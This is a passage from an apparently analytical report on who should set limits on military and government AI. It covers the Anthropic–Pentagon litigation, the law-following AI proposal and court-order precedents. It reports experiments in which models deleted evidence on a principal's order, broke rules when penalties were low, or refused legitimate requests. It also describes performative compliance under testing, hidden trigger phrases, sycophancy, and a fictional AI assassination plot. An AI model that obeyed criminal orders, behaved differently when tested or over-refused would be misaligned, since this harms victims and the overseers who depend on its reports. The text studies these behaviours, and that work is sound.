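The difference between the statutes explains some of the conflict between the courts, and the Washington majority said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition. But that difference does not explain why the courts disagreed about free speech, since both considered the same events. The record gives some support to each court's view. Hegseth had wanted the any-lawful-use term since January, regardless of what Anthropic said in public, but nobody at the Pentagon appears to have called the company a supply-chain risk until newspapers had reported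 the dispute.

The majority's reasoning about training is the most important part of either ruling for anyone writing a specification. A developer that trains a model to decline certain tasks controls the product in a way that denies some of its functions. If that is enough to make the developer a supply-chain risk, the Pentagon could apply the label to a supplier because of what is in its specification, even if the supplier publishes it in full.

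Neither case is over. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the Washington case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). In California, the government was expected to appeal against the August ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*. Its appeal against the March injunction was already on hold, at both sides' request,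 until the Washington court ruled.

The practical effect of the split has not changed since MeriTalk described it in April. Anthropic cannot take Pentagon contracts but can work for other agencies, and defence contractors may use Claude only outside their Pentagon work.

### Who should set the limits

Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in April that military authority belongs to the Commander-in-Chief and the department, "not a tech company". This is the government's best argument, and Amodei largely accepts it. In his statement of 26 February, he wrote that the department makes military decisions and private companies do not. Voters can remove a president who uses surveillance or weapons badly, but they cannot remove Anthropic's chief executive, and a different chief executive might choose much worse limits.

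The government also worried about having to call Anthropic during an operation. Michael declared that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the red lines. No commander would want an operation to wait for that call. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any control over operations beyond its usage policy, and the call was part of an offer to relax that policy. Still, if an exception depends on reaching Anthropic, the company has a say in the operation.

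At the hearing on 19 May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, raised the possibility that the model contains red lines the government doesn't know about, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). A hidden limit would be worse for a commander than a published one, because she could not plan around it. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that the company could not alter its tools without the military's permission. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new version before anyone uses it in operations. With any supplier's model, those tests should catch frequent refusals of military work but could miss a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances. Even Lawfare, in an early critique of the designation, accepted that from the government's perspective Claude raised some real concerns about vendor reliability.

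Anthropic argued that a company may decline to sell its product for some uses. Dunbar told the judges that if the government distrusted Claude, it could choose not to buy it. Refusing to sell gives a company little veto power while others are willing to sell, and Hegseth had said he had many companies to choose from. Judge Lin agreed that the Pentagon could pick any vendor it liked.

But this argument weakens as the number of suppliers falls. If only one company had a model good enough for some military task, its refusal would in practice set government policy on that task. The freedom to refuse also means less if refusing would ruin the company. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars in 2026. Few smaller companies could take that risk over a contract term.

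### Two uses that may be legal

The Pentagon said it did not want to do either of the things Anthropic had excluded. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the exclusions would have restricted it very little. But Parnell called only the surveillance illegal, and even that depends on what counts as mass surveillance.

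Suppose an agency buys the location records of ten million phones from data brokers, who collected them through weather apps and games. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a person's location history. Courts have not settled whether the same rule covers records that the government buys, and US agencies have bought such records without a warrant. For a long time the volume of the data gave people some protection, because no agency employed enough analysts to read it all. A model could work out where each phone spends the night, match the phone to a name, note who went to a protest or a clinic, and write a page on each person.

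Each of these steps might be legal by itself, depending on the agency and its rules. A model limited only by the law would have no clear reason to refuse any of them, and it might see only one at a time.

Autonomous weapons raise a different problem. Suppose a drone's model identifies someone as an enemy fighter and fires without human approval. No treaty specifically bans such weapons, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons regulates but does not prohibit them. The laws of war still require attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, so whether using the drone is legal depends heavily on how well its model can tell them apart. Anthropic objected that Claude could not do this reliably. Under an any-lawful-use term, the customer decides whether the model is reliable enough, even though the customer may know less about how it fails than the company that trained it.

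In both examples, someone has to decide what "lawful" means before the model acts. Under an any-lawful-use term, this will usually be the department's own lawyers. A court might disagree with them years later, if it hears the case at all. People whose movements appear in a secret database are unlikely to know they have anything to sue over.

These gaps in the law don't make a company the right body to fill them. Congress can change surveillance law if it is out of date, and a supplier that writes its own rule in the meantime makes a choice that most people would expect legislators to make. Anthropic's rule was also vague, since it would have been hard to say whether a search covering one city for one week was "mass surveillance", and it did not protect foreigners. The main argument for such a rule is that a model can take on a new kind of surveillance within weeks, while a legislature may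 need years to respond.

### Intermediate terms

In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the federal government, tried to add a similar demand to civilian contracts. Its draft clause prohibited an AI system from refusing work on the basis of the contractor's discretionary policies, but did not require the contractor to retrain the model.

This would have left a supplier with three options if the refusal came from the model's training. It could retrain the model voluntarily, find a system message that lifts the refusal, or argue that the refusal reflects a limit on what the model can safely do rather than a discretionary policy. That last argument was close to Anthropic's position on autonomous weapons.

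GSA's June draft dropped the ban on refusals, so a supplier would not have breached such a ban merely because its model declined a task. In any case, a draft clause binds nobody until the agency adopts it and puts it into contracts.

Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon that allowed use for all lawful purposes, the wording Anthropic had refused. OpenAI also published three exclusions, under which the Pentagon was not to use OpenAI's models for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. OpenAI said it would enforce these partly by technical means, running the models only in the cloud and keeping control of its safety systems, and would also involve staff with security clearances.

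OpenAI's list of exclusions is longer than Anthropic's on paper. But in the contract wording OpenAI first published, the weapons clause applied only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already required human control. Such an exclusion weakens whenever the government relaxes its policy. Amodei called the safety arrangements "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, though he was not a neutral judge of a competitor's deal. The technical controls may matter more than the wording, because a company that runs the model on its own systems can block some requests, which Anthropic could not do with Claude Gov.

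### When the government is the supplier

The limits on Claude held for as long as they did because the Pentagon had to negotiate with a separate company. Anthropic could refuse to sign, publish its reasons and go to court claiming a serious financial loss. The lawsuits then put the memoranda and emails on the public record.

If the government had owned Anthropic, Hegseth's demand would have been an instruction from an owner to a manager. The manager could have objected or resigned, and the government could have appointed a replacement. There would have been no contract to refuse and no independent company to sue the government for retaliation. Private labs might still have declined the work, but the government would not have needed them.

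Under state ownership, usage policies would disappear first, because they are terms between a seller and a buyer. Trained refusals could disappear the next time the model is retrained. Any limit on surveillance or autonomous weapons would then have to be in the specification or in legislation that binds the government as owner. A root rule that only tells the model to obey the law would not restrict uses the law doesn't cover, which may include searching the purchased phone records. To make its model refuse that search, the government would have to name it in the specification or pass a law against it.

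## The proposal that government AI must follow the law

A state that owned an AI lab could make "break no law" one of its model's root rules. The rule would still allow searches of the purchased phone records, but it would forbid much else. *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 paper by the legal researchers O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and two colleagues, makes the fullest case for such a rule. It discusses AI agents, systems that carry out whole tasks on a computer with little supervision, and argues that a government should have to show that its agents will refuse illegal orders before it gives them sensitive work.

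### Officials who can refuse

Governments act through people. A president who wants to jail an opponent without cause needs an investigator to open a file, a prosecutor to bring the charge and a guard to lock the door, and any of them may refuse, whether out of conscience or for fear of prison or a lawsuit. Anyone planning to seize power faces the same difficulty on a larger scale, because soldiers, police officers and clerks would all have to cooperate.

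An AI agent has no career to lose and can't be sent to prison, so these threats don't restrain it if its developer has trained it only to serve its principal. O'Keefe and colleagues call such an agent an "AI henchman". It avoids crimes that would get its principal into trouble, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit, but commits crimes that would help its principal and probably go unnoticed. A law-following AI is just as loyal, except that it refuses to break a defined set of laws, even if nobody would find out. It also avoids illegal methods of carrying out lawful orders.

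Courts could try to make up for the missing fear by making the state pay damages afterwards. The article uses an example set in a prison to show why this may fail. A prisoner will lose his sight unless he takes a medicine every day for a month. He insults a guard, and the warden forges a doctor's note telling the pharmacy to stop the medicine. By the time his lawyer calls back, the damage to his sight is permanent. The state itself may be immune from suit, but the prisoner can sue the warden under a federal civil rights statute, and the state will usually pay the damages for her.

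Now suppose an AI agent runs the prison and sends the same forged note. The statute allows suits only against a "person", which the agent is not. The pharmacist believed the note and did nothing wrong. With no judgment against an official, the state has nothing to pay, and the prisoner gets no compensation.

The article suggests that Congress consider closing this gap by letting people sue the government directly for what its agents do. But taxpayers would pay the damages, and the money would arrive after the prisoner had gone blind. The article therefore proposes building the refusal into the agent. It compares this to a speed bump, which slows cars without a police officer, to the rule that states charter companies only for lawful purposes, and to the rule that keeps convicted felons out of the FBI.

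### Duties without personhood

*Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe 2025) points out that the law imposes duties on persons, so an AI currently has no legal duties of its own. A root rule against breaking "applicable laws" might therefore forbid nothing, because strictly speaking no laws apply to the model.

The proposed solution is to make AI agents "legal actors", which have duties but need not have rights. The law already separates rights from duties for small children, who have rights but few duties. An AI agent can bear duties because it can read a law and change its actions accordingly. If a knife could tell that someone was about to use it for murder, and could retract its blade, the law could reasonably require it to do so.

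Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, doubts much of the proposal but finds it workable for an AI agent to hold assets and face fines in its own name without being a legal person. In Spain, an investment fund or the owners' association of a block of flats already has this status. Britain's authorised unit trusts, a type of pooled investment fund, have a similar one. An AI agent with that status could have its own money for paying damages, and a regulator could withdraw its licence. For a state's own agent, withdrawing the licence would be more useful than a fine, which would only move money from one public account to another.

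*Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) records two objections to the idea. Some participants thought it would draw attention away from the developers. The original article had already answered this objection by proposing that developers and users have their own duty to ensure that their agents follow the law. Other participants thought that no tribunal could fairly find an agent in breach of a duty without giving it some rights, such as a right of appeal, and the workshop report accepts this point.

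A specification can prohibit the model from doing anything that would be illegal for a human official in the same position, even before legislators settle this.

### An order to kill a rival

In 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled on when a former president can face prosecution for official acts. In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor imagined a president ordering the Navy's SEAL Team Six to assassinate a political rival. The team's members would have a legal duty to refuse, whether or not the president could be prosecuted. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) ask in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* what would happen if the team consisted of AI agents.

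*Law-Following AI* (2025) describes a scenario set in 2032. Polls show President Palmer losing to Senator Stephens in several key swing states but doing much better against his running mate, whom she would rather face. Her AI military advisers can pass her orders directly to the armed forces, a system meant for emergencies when she cannot reach the defence secretary. She secretly uses one of them to order "Cyber SEAL Team Six", a group of AI hacking agents, to kill Stephens. The agents take control of his self-driving campaign bus as it crosses the Mackinac Bridge and steer it off, killing everyone on board. They imitate the coding style of foreign hackers to hide who did it.

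With a human team, the president would have had to find several people willing to risk a murder charge, but in the story she needs nobody. If the agents followed the law, the adviser would refuse to pass on the order, and the hacking team would refuse to carry it out if it arrived some other way. The law here is clear, so even a model with modest legal skill should apply it correctly.

A careful president would probably split the order among several agents. She could have one compile the senator's travel plans "for his protection" and another look for flaws in the bus's software "as a safety audit". Both tasks can be legitimate. Only the agent that takes control of the bus does something plainly criminal, and someone could tell it that the bus is empty and the operation is an exercise. A law-following agent can refuse an illegal task only if it recognises that the task is illegal, so the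 agents would need to share enough information for at least one of them to recognise the plan.

A simpler remedy would be to keep AI agents out of such work altogether. The proposal leaves this option open but lists three drawbacks: the public would lose faster and cheaper services, foreign rivals might not show the same restraint, and governments may need trusted AI systems to monitor untrusted ones.

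### Which laws, and how sure the model must be

The article would start by having agents obey constitutional law, the core of criminal law and basic rules on civil wrongs, but not minor laws such as those against jaywalking. A short list is easier to test, but it leaves gaps. A reader commenting on O'Keefe's earlier post *Law Following AI 1* objects that legislators wrote today's laws with today's technology in mind. The purchased phone records are one example. The article accepts that AI agents will also need new laws.

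The model also needs a threshold for refusing acts that may be illegal. The article does not propose a specific probability, but it would let agents take some legal risk, because the law is often unclear and an agent that refused whenever it had any doubt would be useless.

Suppose a ministry gives its agents 1,000 orders, 10 of them unlawful (these numbers are invented). The model estimates the chance that each order is unlawful and refuses if the estimate reaches a threshold.

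| Invented example | Threshold of 10% | Threshold of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful orders refused | 9 | 5 |
| Unlawful orders carried out (wrongful compliance) | 1 | 5 |
| Lawful orders refused (wrongful refusal) | 30 | 1 |
| Lawful orders carried out | 960 | 989 |

The lower threshold stops four more unlawful orders and causes 29 more wrongful refusals, or about seven for each unlawful order stopped. That would be well worth accepting if the four orders were for killings, but the ministry would have reason to complain if they were for contracts with a missing form. A specification could therefore set a low threshold for acts that kill, imprison or spy on people and a high one for routine administration.

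At the 10% threshold, 30 of the 39 refusals are mistakes, so officials would mostly experience the safeguard as a nuisance. If a lawless government gave 200 unlawful orders out of a thousand and the model's error rates stayed the same, the model would refuse 180 of them and only 24 lawful ones. So officials in a law-abiding government would have the most reason to ask for a looser setting, which a later government would inherit.

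An agent could also pause and ask a human lawyer, as the article recommends for hard cases. At the lower threshold, it would do so 39 times per thousand orders. A ministry could probably manage that, but not during a military operation.

The article mainly suggests that the agent estimate legality by predicting what a court would decide, ignoring any chance of bribing the judge, hiding evidence or getting a presidential pardon. This method works poorly for rules that bind the executive but are rarely tested in court. It also does not settle whose reading of the law the model should follow when a minister and a court disagree.

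### Intent, agencies and funding

Many offences depend on what a person knew or intended. Searching a bus's software for flaws is a service if the aim is to fix them, but it is part of a murder if the aim is to crash the bus. The article suggests that courts could apply such laws to AI by treating an agent as knowing whatever was in its input, or by inferring its intent from its instructions and written reasoning. It also suggests that legislators could write versions of some offences that omit the mental element. For example, an agent would break the rule by making a false statement to get someone's property, regardless of what it "knew".

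An agent deciding whether to refuse can avoid making the false statement without anyone settling whether AI systems have intentions. It is harder for the agent to determine what the official giving the order intends, and she may be lying about it.

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan are firmest that AI must follow the law when it helps exercise the government's most coercive domestic powers: surveillance, investigation, prosecution, policing and prisons. They would probably exempt an agent that designs leaflets for national parks. The longer article also discusses military and intelligence work. A state-owned lab would make it harder to apply different rules to different uses, because the same model might both write the leaflets and search phone records. Either the strict rules would have to apply everywhere, or the lab would need a reliable way to switch them on for certain agencies, which someone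 could also use to switch them off.

Under the proposal, Congress would enforce the requirement through its control of public money. It could fund agencies to buy and run AI agents on condition that the agents are law-following, define what that means and choose the test. An agent would have to pass the test before an agency could use it. Congress could also declare official acts by untested agents void, so that a tax demand from one would have no legal effect. If a state-owned lab earned its own revenue from customers, the condition would have to cover the agencies that use the model as well as the lab's budget.

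The proposal's main weakness is that it is hard to prove a model follows the law. Hernandez Delgado warns of "performative compliance", in which a model behaves lawfully during tests but differently afterwards, and recommends new tests whenever an agent's tools or surroundings change. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) adds that very capable agents might avoid obvious violations while committing ones that people cannot detect. A hidden phrase could also switch off the model's legal limits, and a lab that tests its own model for its own government has little reason to look hard for one.

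### What models do when a principal orders a crime

*I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) describes the closest experiment to the henchman scenario. Sixteen models were each run ten times as an agent that monitored staff messages at a fictional cryptocurrency firm. The agent had developer instructions to protect the firm's profits and to delete messages that could create legal liability. In the messages, an employee finds evidence of fraud, goes to meet the chief executive in the basement and then writes that he is stuck there and bleeding. The chief executive tells the agent that the matter has been taken care of "permanently" and orders it to delete everything the man sent that day.

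Twelve models obeyed in at least half of their runs, including seven that obeyed every time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2 never obeyed. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee in all ten runs, while the company's older GPT-4.1 deleted the evidence in all ten. This suggests that training can change this behaviour a lot.

The experiment used a single scenario, and developers have since replaced most of these models. The set-up also resembled one that Anthropic had published, so the four models that refused may have detected that they were being tested. The twelve that obeyed are therefore more informative.

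*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested a more mundane offence. Twelve models, mostly open ones that companies can run themselves, had to buy printer toner under a state regulation that favoured suppliers with an environmental certificate. Those suppliers charged nearly twice as much. When the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no penalty, ten models complied every time. Adding that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400 cut Gemini 3 Flash's compliance from 100% to 34%. A henchman treats the law the same way, comparing the penalty with the savings from breaking it.

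Compliance fell further when an employee pressed the model with an urgent deadline. With the small fine and a softer wording of the rule, every model complied 9% of the time or less. When the researchers added an instruction to follow all applicable laws whatever the user asked, only Qwen 3.5 returned to 100%. A sentence in a system message is evidently a weak way to make an agent follow the law, though models might follow a rule against killing more reliably than one about toner.

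Studies of blunter requests give mixed results. Hernandez Delgado cites a 2025 test in which most of the eight models refused more than 90% of 322 requests for help breaking the laws of war. But *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) found that ChatGPT complied with 44.4% of 18 requests about disinformation and censorship, its lowest compliance rate of any category. Some of what those requests asked for may be legal in some countries, so the figure does not measure lawbreaking directly.

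An earlier study, *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025), built its prompts from Chinese and American court cases. The models it tested helped more readily with crimes against society at large than with crimes against people or property. If newer models share this tendency, it is a problem for government work, where the victim of an abuse is often the public.

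### Objections and replies

O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the law permits some terrible things and that under an autocracy law-following agents could become tools of repression. They defend the law as a better source of limits than a company's own values, because elected legislators make it, anyone can read it, and courts settle disputes about it. They would still allow other limits. A root rule could therefore supplement the rule to obey the law by prohibiting mass surveillance that the law allows.

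Training a model to respect rules can also go too far. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) asked models for help evading rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority. One request came from a journalist under authoritarian censorship. The models refused 75.4% of the time, often after discussing what was wrong with the rule. These users were private people, whereas a law-following agent in government would mainly have to refuse its own superiors. But the same state-owned model might well serve both private people and government officials.

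Another objection is that models will misread the law. Hernandez Delgado argues that an agent that follows the letter of the law will find loopholes, while one that follows its spirit needs the kind of moral judgement the proposal was supposed to avoid. The authors also worry about loopholes, and about one judge's mistaken ruling changing the conduct of every agent at once. They suggest that panels of randomly chosen judges could hear such cases.

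AI models' ignorance of the law is becoming less of a problem. According to the workshop report, o3 earned several A+ grades on law school exams in 2025, while GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in 2022. In the toner experiment, models mentioned the regulation in 96% of the cases where they broke it, so most of those failures had little to do with not knowing the rule.

Refusals can also lead to deaths. The workshop report gives the example of an autonomous weapon that wrongly refuses to fire on a lawful target and leaves allied soldiers exposed. A government that must prove its AI complies with the law before using it may also adopt AI too slowly. The report is optimistic that careful design can limit the delay, but it does not show how. A general exception for emergencies would be risky, because urgency was the most effective way to make the models in the toner experiment break the rule.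 It would be safer for a legislature to list in advance what an agent may do in an emergency and who must confirm that there is one.

As with OpenAI's rule on applicable laws, a party that controls the legislature could legalise an abuse, such as detaining its critics, and the agent would then help. The paper's answer is that American laws have to pass two chambers with different electorates, and that courts can strike them down. These checks are reassuring only while the chambers and courts remain independent. Putting the constitution on the agent's list of laws would help, but the agent would then have to judge whether a new statute is constitutional. The legislature could also repeal the funding condition in the bill that legalised the abuse. It would at least have to do so in public, whereas a minister who controls the lab could have the model retrained secretly.

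## When a minister and a court disagree about the law

A model that must not break the law needs a rule for whose reading of it to use when a minister's lawyers and a judge disagree. British courts dealt with such a disagreement in *M v Home Office*, which began with a deportation flight in May 1991. By contrast, American law since 2025 has given the president more control over how officials read the law and limited how many people one court order can protect.

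### A deportation flight to Zaire

M was a teacher from Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, who claimed asylum in Britain in September 1990. He said the authorities had detained and beaten him for organising a strike. The Home Office, the ministry in charge of immigration, did not believe him and arranged to remove him at 6.30 p.m. on 1 May 1991. The House of Lords' judgment in *In re M* (1993) recounts what followed almost minute by minute.

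With an hour to go, M's new lawyers went before a High Court judge, Mr Justice Garland. He wanted M to stay until another judge could hear the case the next day, and he believed the Home Office's barrister had promised this. The barrister had not meant to promise anything. A government solicitor telephoned to stop the removal, but the aircraft left anyway. M then spent almost three hours in Paris, where officials could have turned him back but let him fly on.

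Garland learned of this at home at about 11.20 p.m. He ordered the Home Secretary by telephone to bring M back, and put the order in writing about an hour later. Officials began to comply, and by the next day M had a seat on an evening flight from Kinshasa to London.

At 4 p.m. that day the Home Secretary, Kenneth Baker, first heard of the case. Officials told him that Garland had exceeded his powers, because a court could not give the Crown a mandatory order. They also warned it would be very hard to remove M a second time. Baker agreed that M should not return, subject to advice from the government's barristers, who thought the Home Office could reasonably wait if it challenged the order quickly. Officials cancelled the seat. The next morning Garland accepted that he had lacked the power to make the order. Later that day the Home Office decided to bring M back, but it could no longer find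 him. He eventually contacted his solicitors from Nigeria and then disappeared.

In November 1991 the Court of Appeal found Baker in contempt of court, the first such finding against a British minister. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, upheld the finding in July 1993 but replaced Baker's name with that of his office. Lord Woolf, who gave the main judgment, concluded that courts can issue such orders against ministers. But Baker would have had to obey either way, because a High Court order binds until a court sets it aside, even if the government's lawyers think the judge had no power to make it. Lord Templeman added that, under the government's argument, ministers would obey the law "as a matter of grace and not as a matter of ...".

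Woolf's one narrow exception allows a minister to delay complying where that is reasonable, usually on legal advice. The minister must still return to the court as soon as practicable and meanwhile take all appropriate steps to protect the person the order favours. Baker's department had told M that he did not need to come back urgently and asked him to keep in touch.

The switch from Baker to his office was partly a kindness to a politician who had followed advice, but it also made the ruling more useful. Several officials had contributed to the failure, and a court can rarely establish what each of them did, because governments keep their internal advice confidential. A finding against the office doesn't require that inquiry, and it still applies after the minister leaves. Baker had left the Home Office before the Lords ruled, and a successor, Michael Howard, told Parliament that the department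 was liable for M's legal costs, as Hansard (1993), the record of its debates, shows. The House of Lords accepted that a court should not fine a department and left any further consequences to Parliament.

A specification could treat court orders the same way. An order addressed to the Home Secretary would bind the Home Office's model regardless of who held the post or what instructions they had given it.

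The case also poses a problem for one idea in the law-following AI proposal, that a model should judge legality by predicting what a court would decide. On 2 May 1991, a good predictor would have expected a court to side with Baker. A House of Lords ruling from 1989 supported his advisers, and Garland agreed with them within a day. A model relying on that prediction would have cancelled M's seat, and two years later the Lords would have found that decision wrong. Obeying the order until a court lifted it would have kept M on the flight and required no prediction.

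### Whose reading binds officials

In the US executive branch, the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general are "controlling on all employees in the conduct of their official duties" under Executive Order 14215, which Trump signed on 18 February 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (2025), bars employees from presenting a different reading of the law as the position of the United States, whether in regulations, guidance or court, without permission from the president or written permission from the attorney general.

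The order leaves the courts' powers unchanged. Judges can still reject the president's reading of the law, nothing in the text permits an agency to ignore a judgment, and officials must carry out the order consistently with applicable law. The order mainly affects the many questions that no court has decided. It also limits what judges hear, because an agency whose experts disagree with the attorney general cannot say so in court.

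Three Democratic Party committees sued over the order's possible effect on the Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law. In June 2025 a district judge dismissed their case, *Democratic National Committee v. Trump*, because they had not shown that the White House had used the order, or was about to use it, to tell the commission how to interpret the law. The dismissal did not settle whether the order is lawful.

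A model is not an "employee" under the order, which takes its definition from a statute about people. But an administration that owned a lab could write the same rule into the model's specification.

The president can also dismiss agency heads who read a statute differently from him or the attorney general. In March 2025 Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a commissioner of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, although a statute let him do so only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine Supreme Court justices held that this protection was unconstitutional. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to the president alone, and that officers who use it stay accountable to him only if he can remove them.

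The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists among the open questions whether the ruling applies to lower-ranking officers, administrative judges and ordinary civil servants. It also notes that on the same day the Court kept removal protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank. Gillian Metzger, an administrative law expert, told the ABA Journal that the ruling could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees.

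### A model trained on the president's views

According to the theory of the "unitary executive", all executive power belongs to the president personally. In practice, even a president who could fire anyone would struggle to direct nearly three million employees, since he never hears about most of their decisions. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, argues that AI could remove this limit.

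Rozenshtein, a law professor, expects AI to expand presidential power in four ways. AI-enabled attacks could justify near-permanent emergency powers, automated surveillance could let agencies enforce every law against everyone, machine-written messages could drown out critics, and secret military systems could act before Congress or a court knew. He also thinks AI could give the president control over how officials use these powers. His example is "TrumpGPT", a model trained on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts. Officials would run their memos through it, and White House staff would periodically show the president a sample of its answers to keep it accurate. It could produce a presidential opinion on wetlands permits or organic labels even if the president had never thought about either.

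In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with Rozenshtein, Goldsmith doubted that a president's preferences are stable enough to train a model on, or that the US government could build one within three to five years. He also asked what would happen to what officials learn by arguing with each other. Rozenshtein answered that the model would only have to represent the president better than today's officials do. He thought this was most feasible for routine decisions, and said it would not be hard to build a model that scores every asylum application. A president could then tune it to refuse or accept everyone.

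In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026) expects a model that advises the president to bring a bigger change than one that passes his views down. He sketches a central interface connected to separate AI agents, perhaps one for each department or for each task, such as briefings or legal analysis. Keeping the agents' data separate might stop one agent's invented facts from reaching the others. DiNapoli, an army lawyer, finds few legal limits on such a model. The Fourth Amendment restricts what data it can use, a records statute may require staff to keep its answers, and the Constitution may bar the president from letting it make his decisions. But most current restrictions on government AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which do not legally bind the president.

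If the president adopted the legal analysis agent's answer as his own opinion, Executive Order 14215 would make it binding on every employee. The answer would also bind every agency model whose specification contained the same rule. This could happen without any lawyer having worked through the agent's reading of the statute. DiNapoli warns about sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. In legal advice, sycophancy would favour whatever the president already wanted to do.

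The main argument for tighter presidential control is that voters choose the president but not the officials under him. The order and the Supreme Court both rely on this argument, and the Court adds that the public knows whom to blame when one person is in charge. The Court also doubts that independent agencies are really independent, since freedom from the president often leaves them more dependent on Congress. Goldsmith asked Rozenshtein why anyone should call the arrangement a dictatorship if the president is elected and the law constrains the AI. The question is fair, because an asylum system where the result depends on which official opens the file is not obviously more democratic than one that follows an elected president's policy.

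Rozenshtein replied that nobody is sure how to make an AI obey the law, that the next president would inherit the same machinery, and that Congress and the civil service arguably also help express what voters want. He suggests in his lecture that slow procedures and dissenting experts may help protect Americans from tyranny. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter point out in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (2026) that conscientious employees exposed the torture of prisoners at Abu Ghraib and many other abuses, whereas a government would build its AI systems to keep secrets.

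The accountability argument works best for decisions that the president makes himself and the public can see. Most of TrumpGPT's decisions would not be like this. If it refused a permit because it inferred that the president would, and the refusal proved disastrous, he could truthfully say that he had never considered the matter. Voters also cannot punish a president for a reading of the law that they never hear about, and a president in his second term cannot run again.

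### Whom a court order protects

Courts can still reject the president's reading of the law, but since 2025 a single ruling usually protects fewer people. Trump had ordered agencies to stop recognising the citizenship of some children born in the United States, depending on their parents' immigration status. Three district courts blocked the policy for everyone. In *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025), the Supreme Court held by six to three that such "universal injunctions" probably exceed the powers that Congress has given federal courts. It said that an injunction should protect the people who sued. Others may benefit from it, but they cannot enforce it. The Court did not decide whether the citizenship policy was lawful.

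Justice Barrett's majority opinion also separates a court's judgment, which settles what the parties must do, from the opinion that gives its reasons. If a judge in Alaska holds that a criminal statute is unconstitutional, the government can still prosecute someone under it in Maryland. Plaintiffs can get wider protection by suing on behalf of a whole class. The Court left open whether judges can strike down an agency's rule for everybody under a different statute. Justice Jackson objected in dissent that the ruling lets the executive choose, in part, whether to obey the law. Lord Templeman had a similar worry in 1993.

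The government's lawyer told the Supreme Court that the administration would respect the Court's opinions as well as its judgments, but he made no such promise about the opinions of lower courts.

### Three rules for a model

A specification that says only "follow the law" could mean at least three things. The model could follow the executive's lawyers, any court order, or only final judgments and binding orders addressed to its operator (here, the agency that runs it). The table applies each rule to an agency that searches purchased phone records.

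| Situation | Executive's lawyers | Any court order | Final judgments and binding orders to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A judge orders the search to stop, and a higher court then suspends the order | Searches whenever the lawyers allow it, even before the suspension | May never resume, because a court did order it to stop | Stops, then may resume after the suspension |
| One trial court forbids the search and another allows it | Follows the ruling the lawyers prefer | Stops for everyone | Leaves out the people who won, searches the rest |
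| A secret legal opinion approves the search and nobody has sued | Searches | No answer | No answer |

Suppose a judge orders the agency at noon to stop its search, and at six an appeals court stays the order, suspending it during the appeal. In those six hours, a model that follows the government's lawyers could do what Baker's officials did, on advice that may be honest, but it could finish the search in minutes. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that AI may act too quickly for courts to intervene at all. The rule about binding orders gives the right result throughout, because the model stops at noon and may start again at six.

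A stay doesn't make the search legal, however. In the citizenship case, the Supreme Court suspended parts of three injunctions without ruling on the policy itself. A model with a root rule against lawbreaking would therefore still have to decide at six whether the search was lawful. If it refused to resume, it would still be obeying an order that a higher court had just suspended. A reasonable compromise would be to resume the search but do nothing irreversible, such as sending out names, until a person with authority had confirmed that the stay covered it.

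Conflicting rulings are not rare. Federal courts in California and Washington reached opposite conclusions about Anthropic within a month. Suppose a judge in Maryland forbids the agency to search the records of five people who sued, and a judge in Texas dismisses a similar case. The attorney general would presumably prefer the Texas ruling, but if the model followed his preference and searched the five people's records, the agency would be in contempt. If the model instead obeyed any court order and read it broadly, the judge most hostile to the programme could stop the programme nationwide. The government complained of this in the citizenship case, saying that challengers had to win only once while it had to win everywhere.

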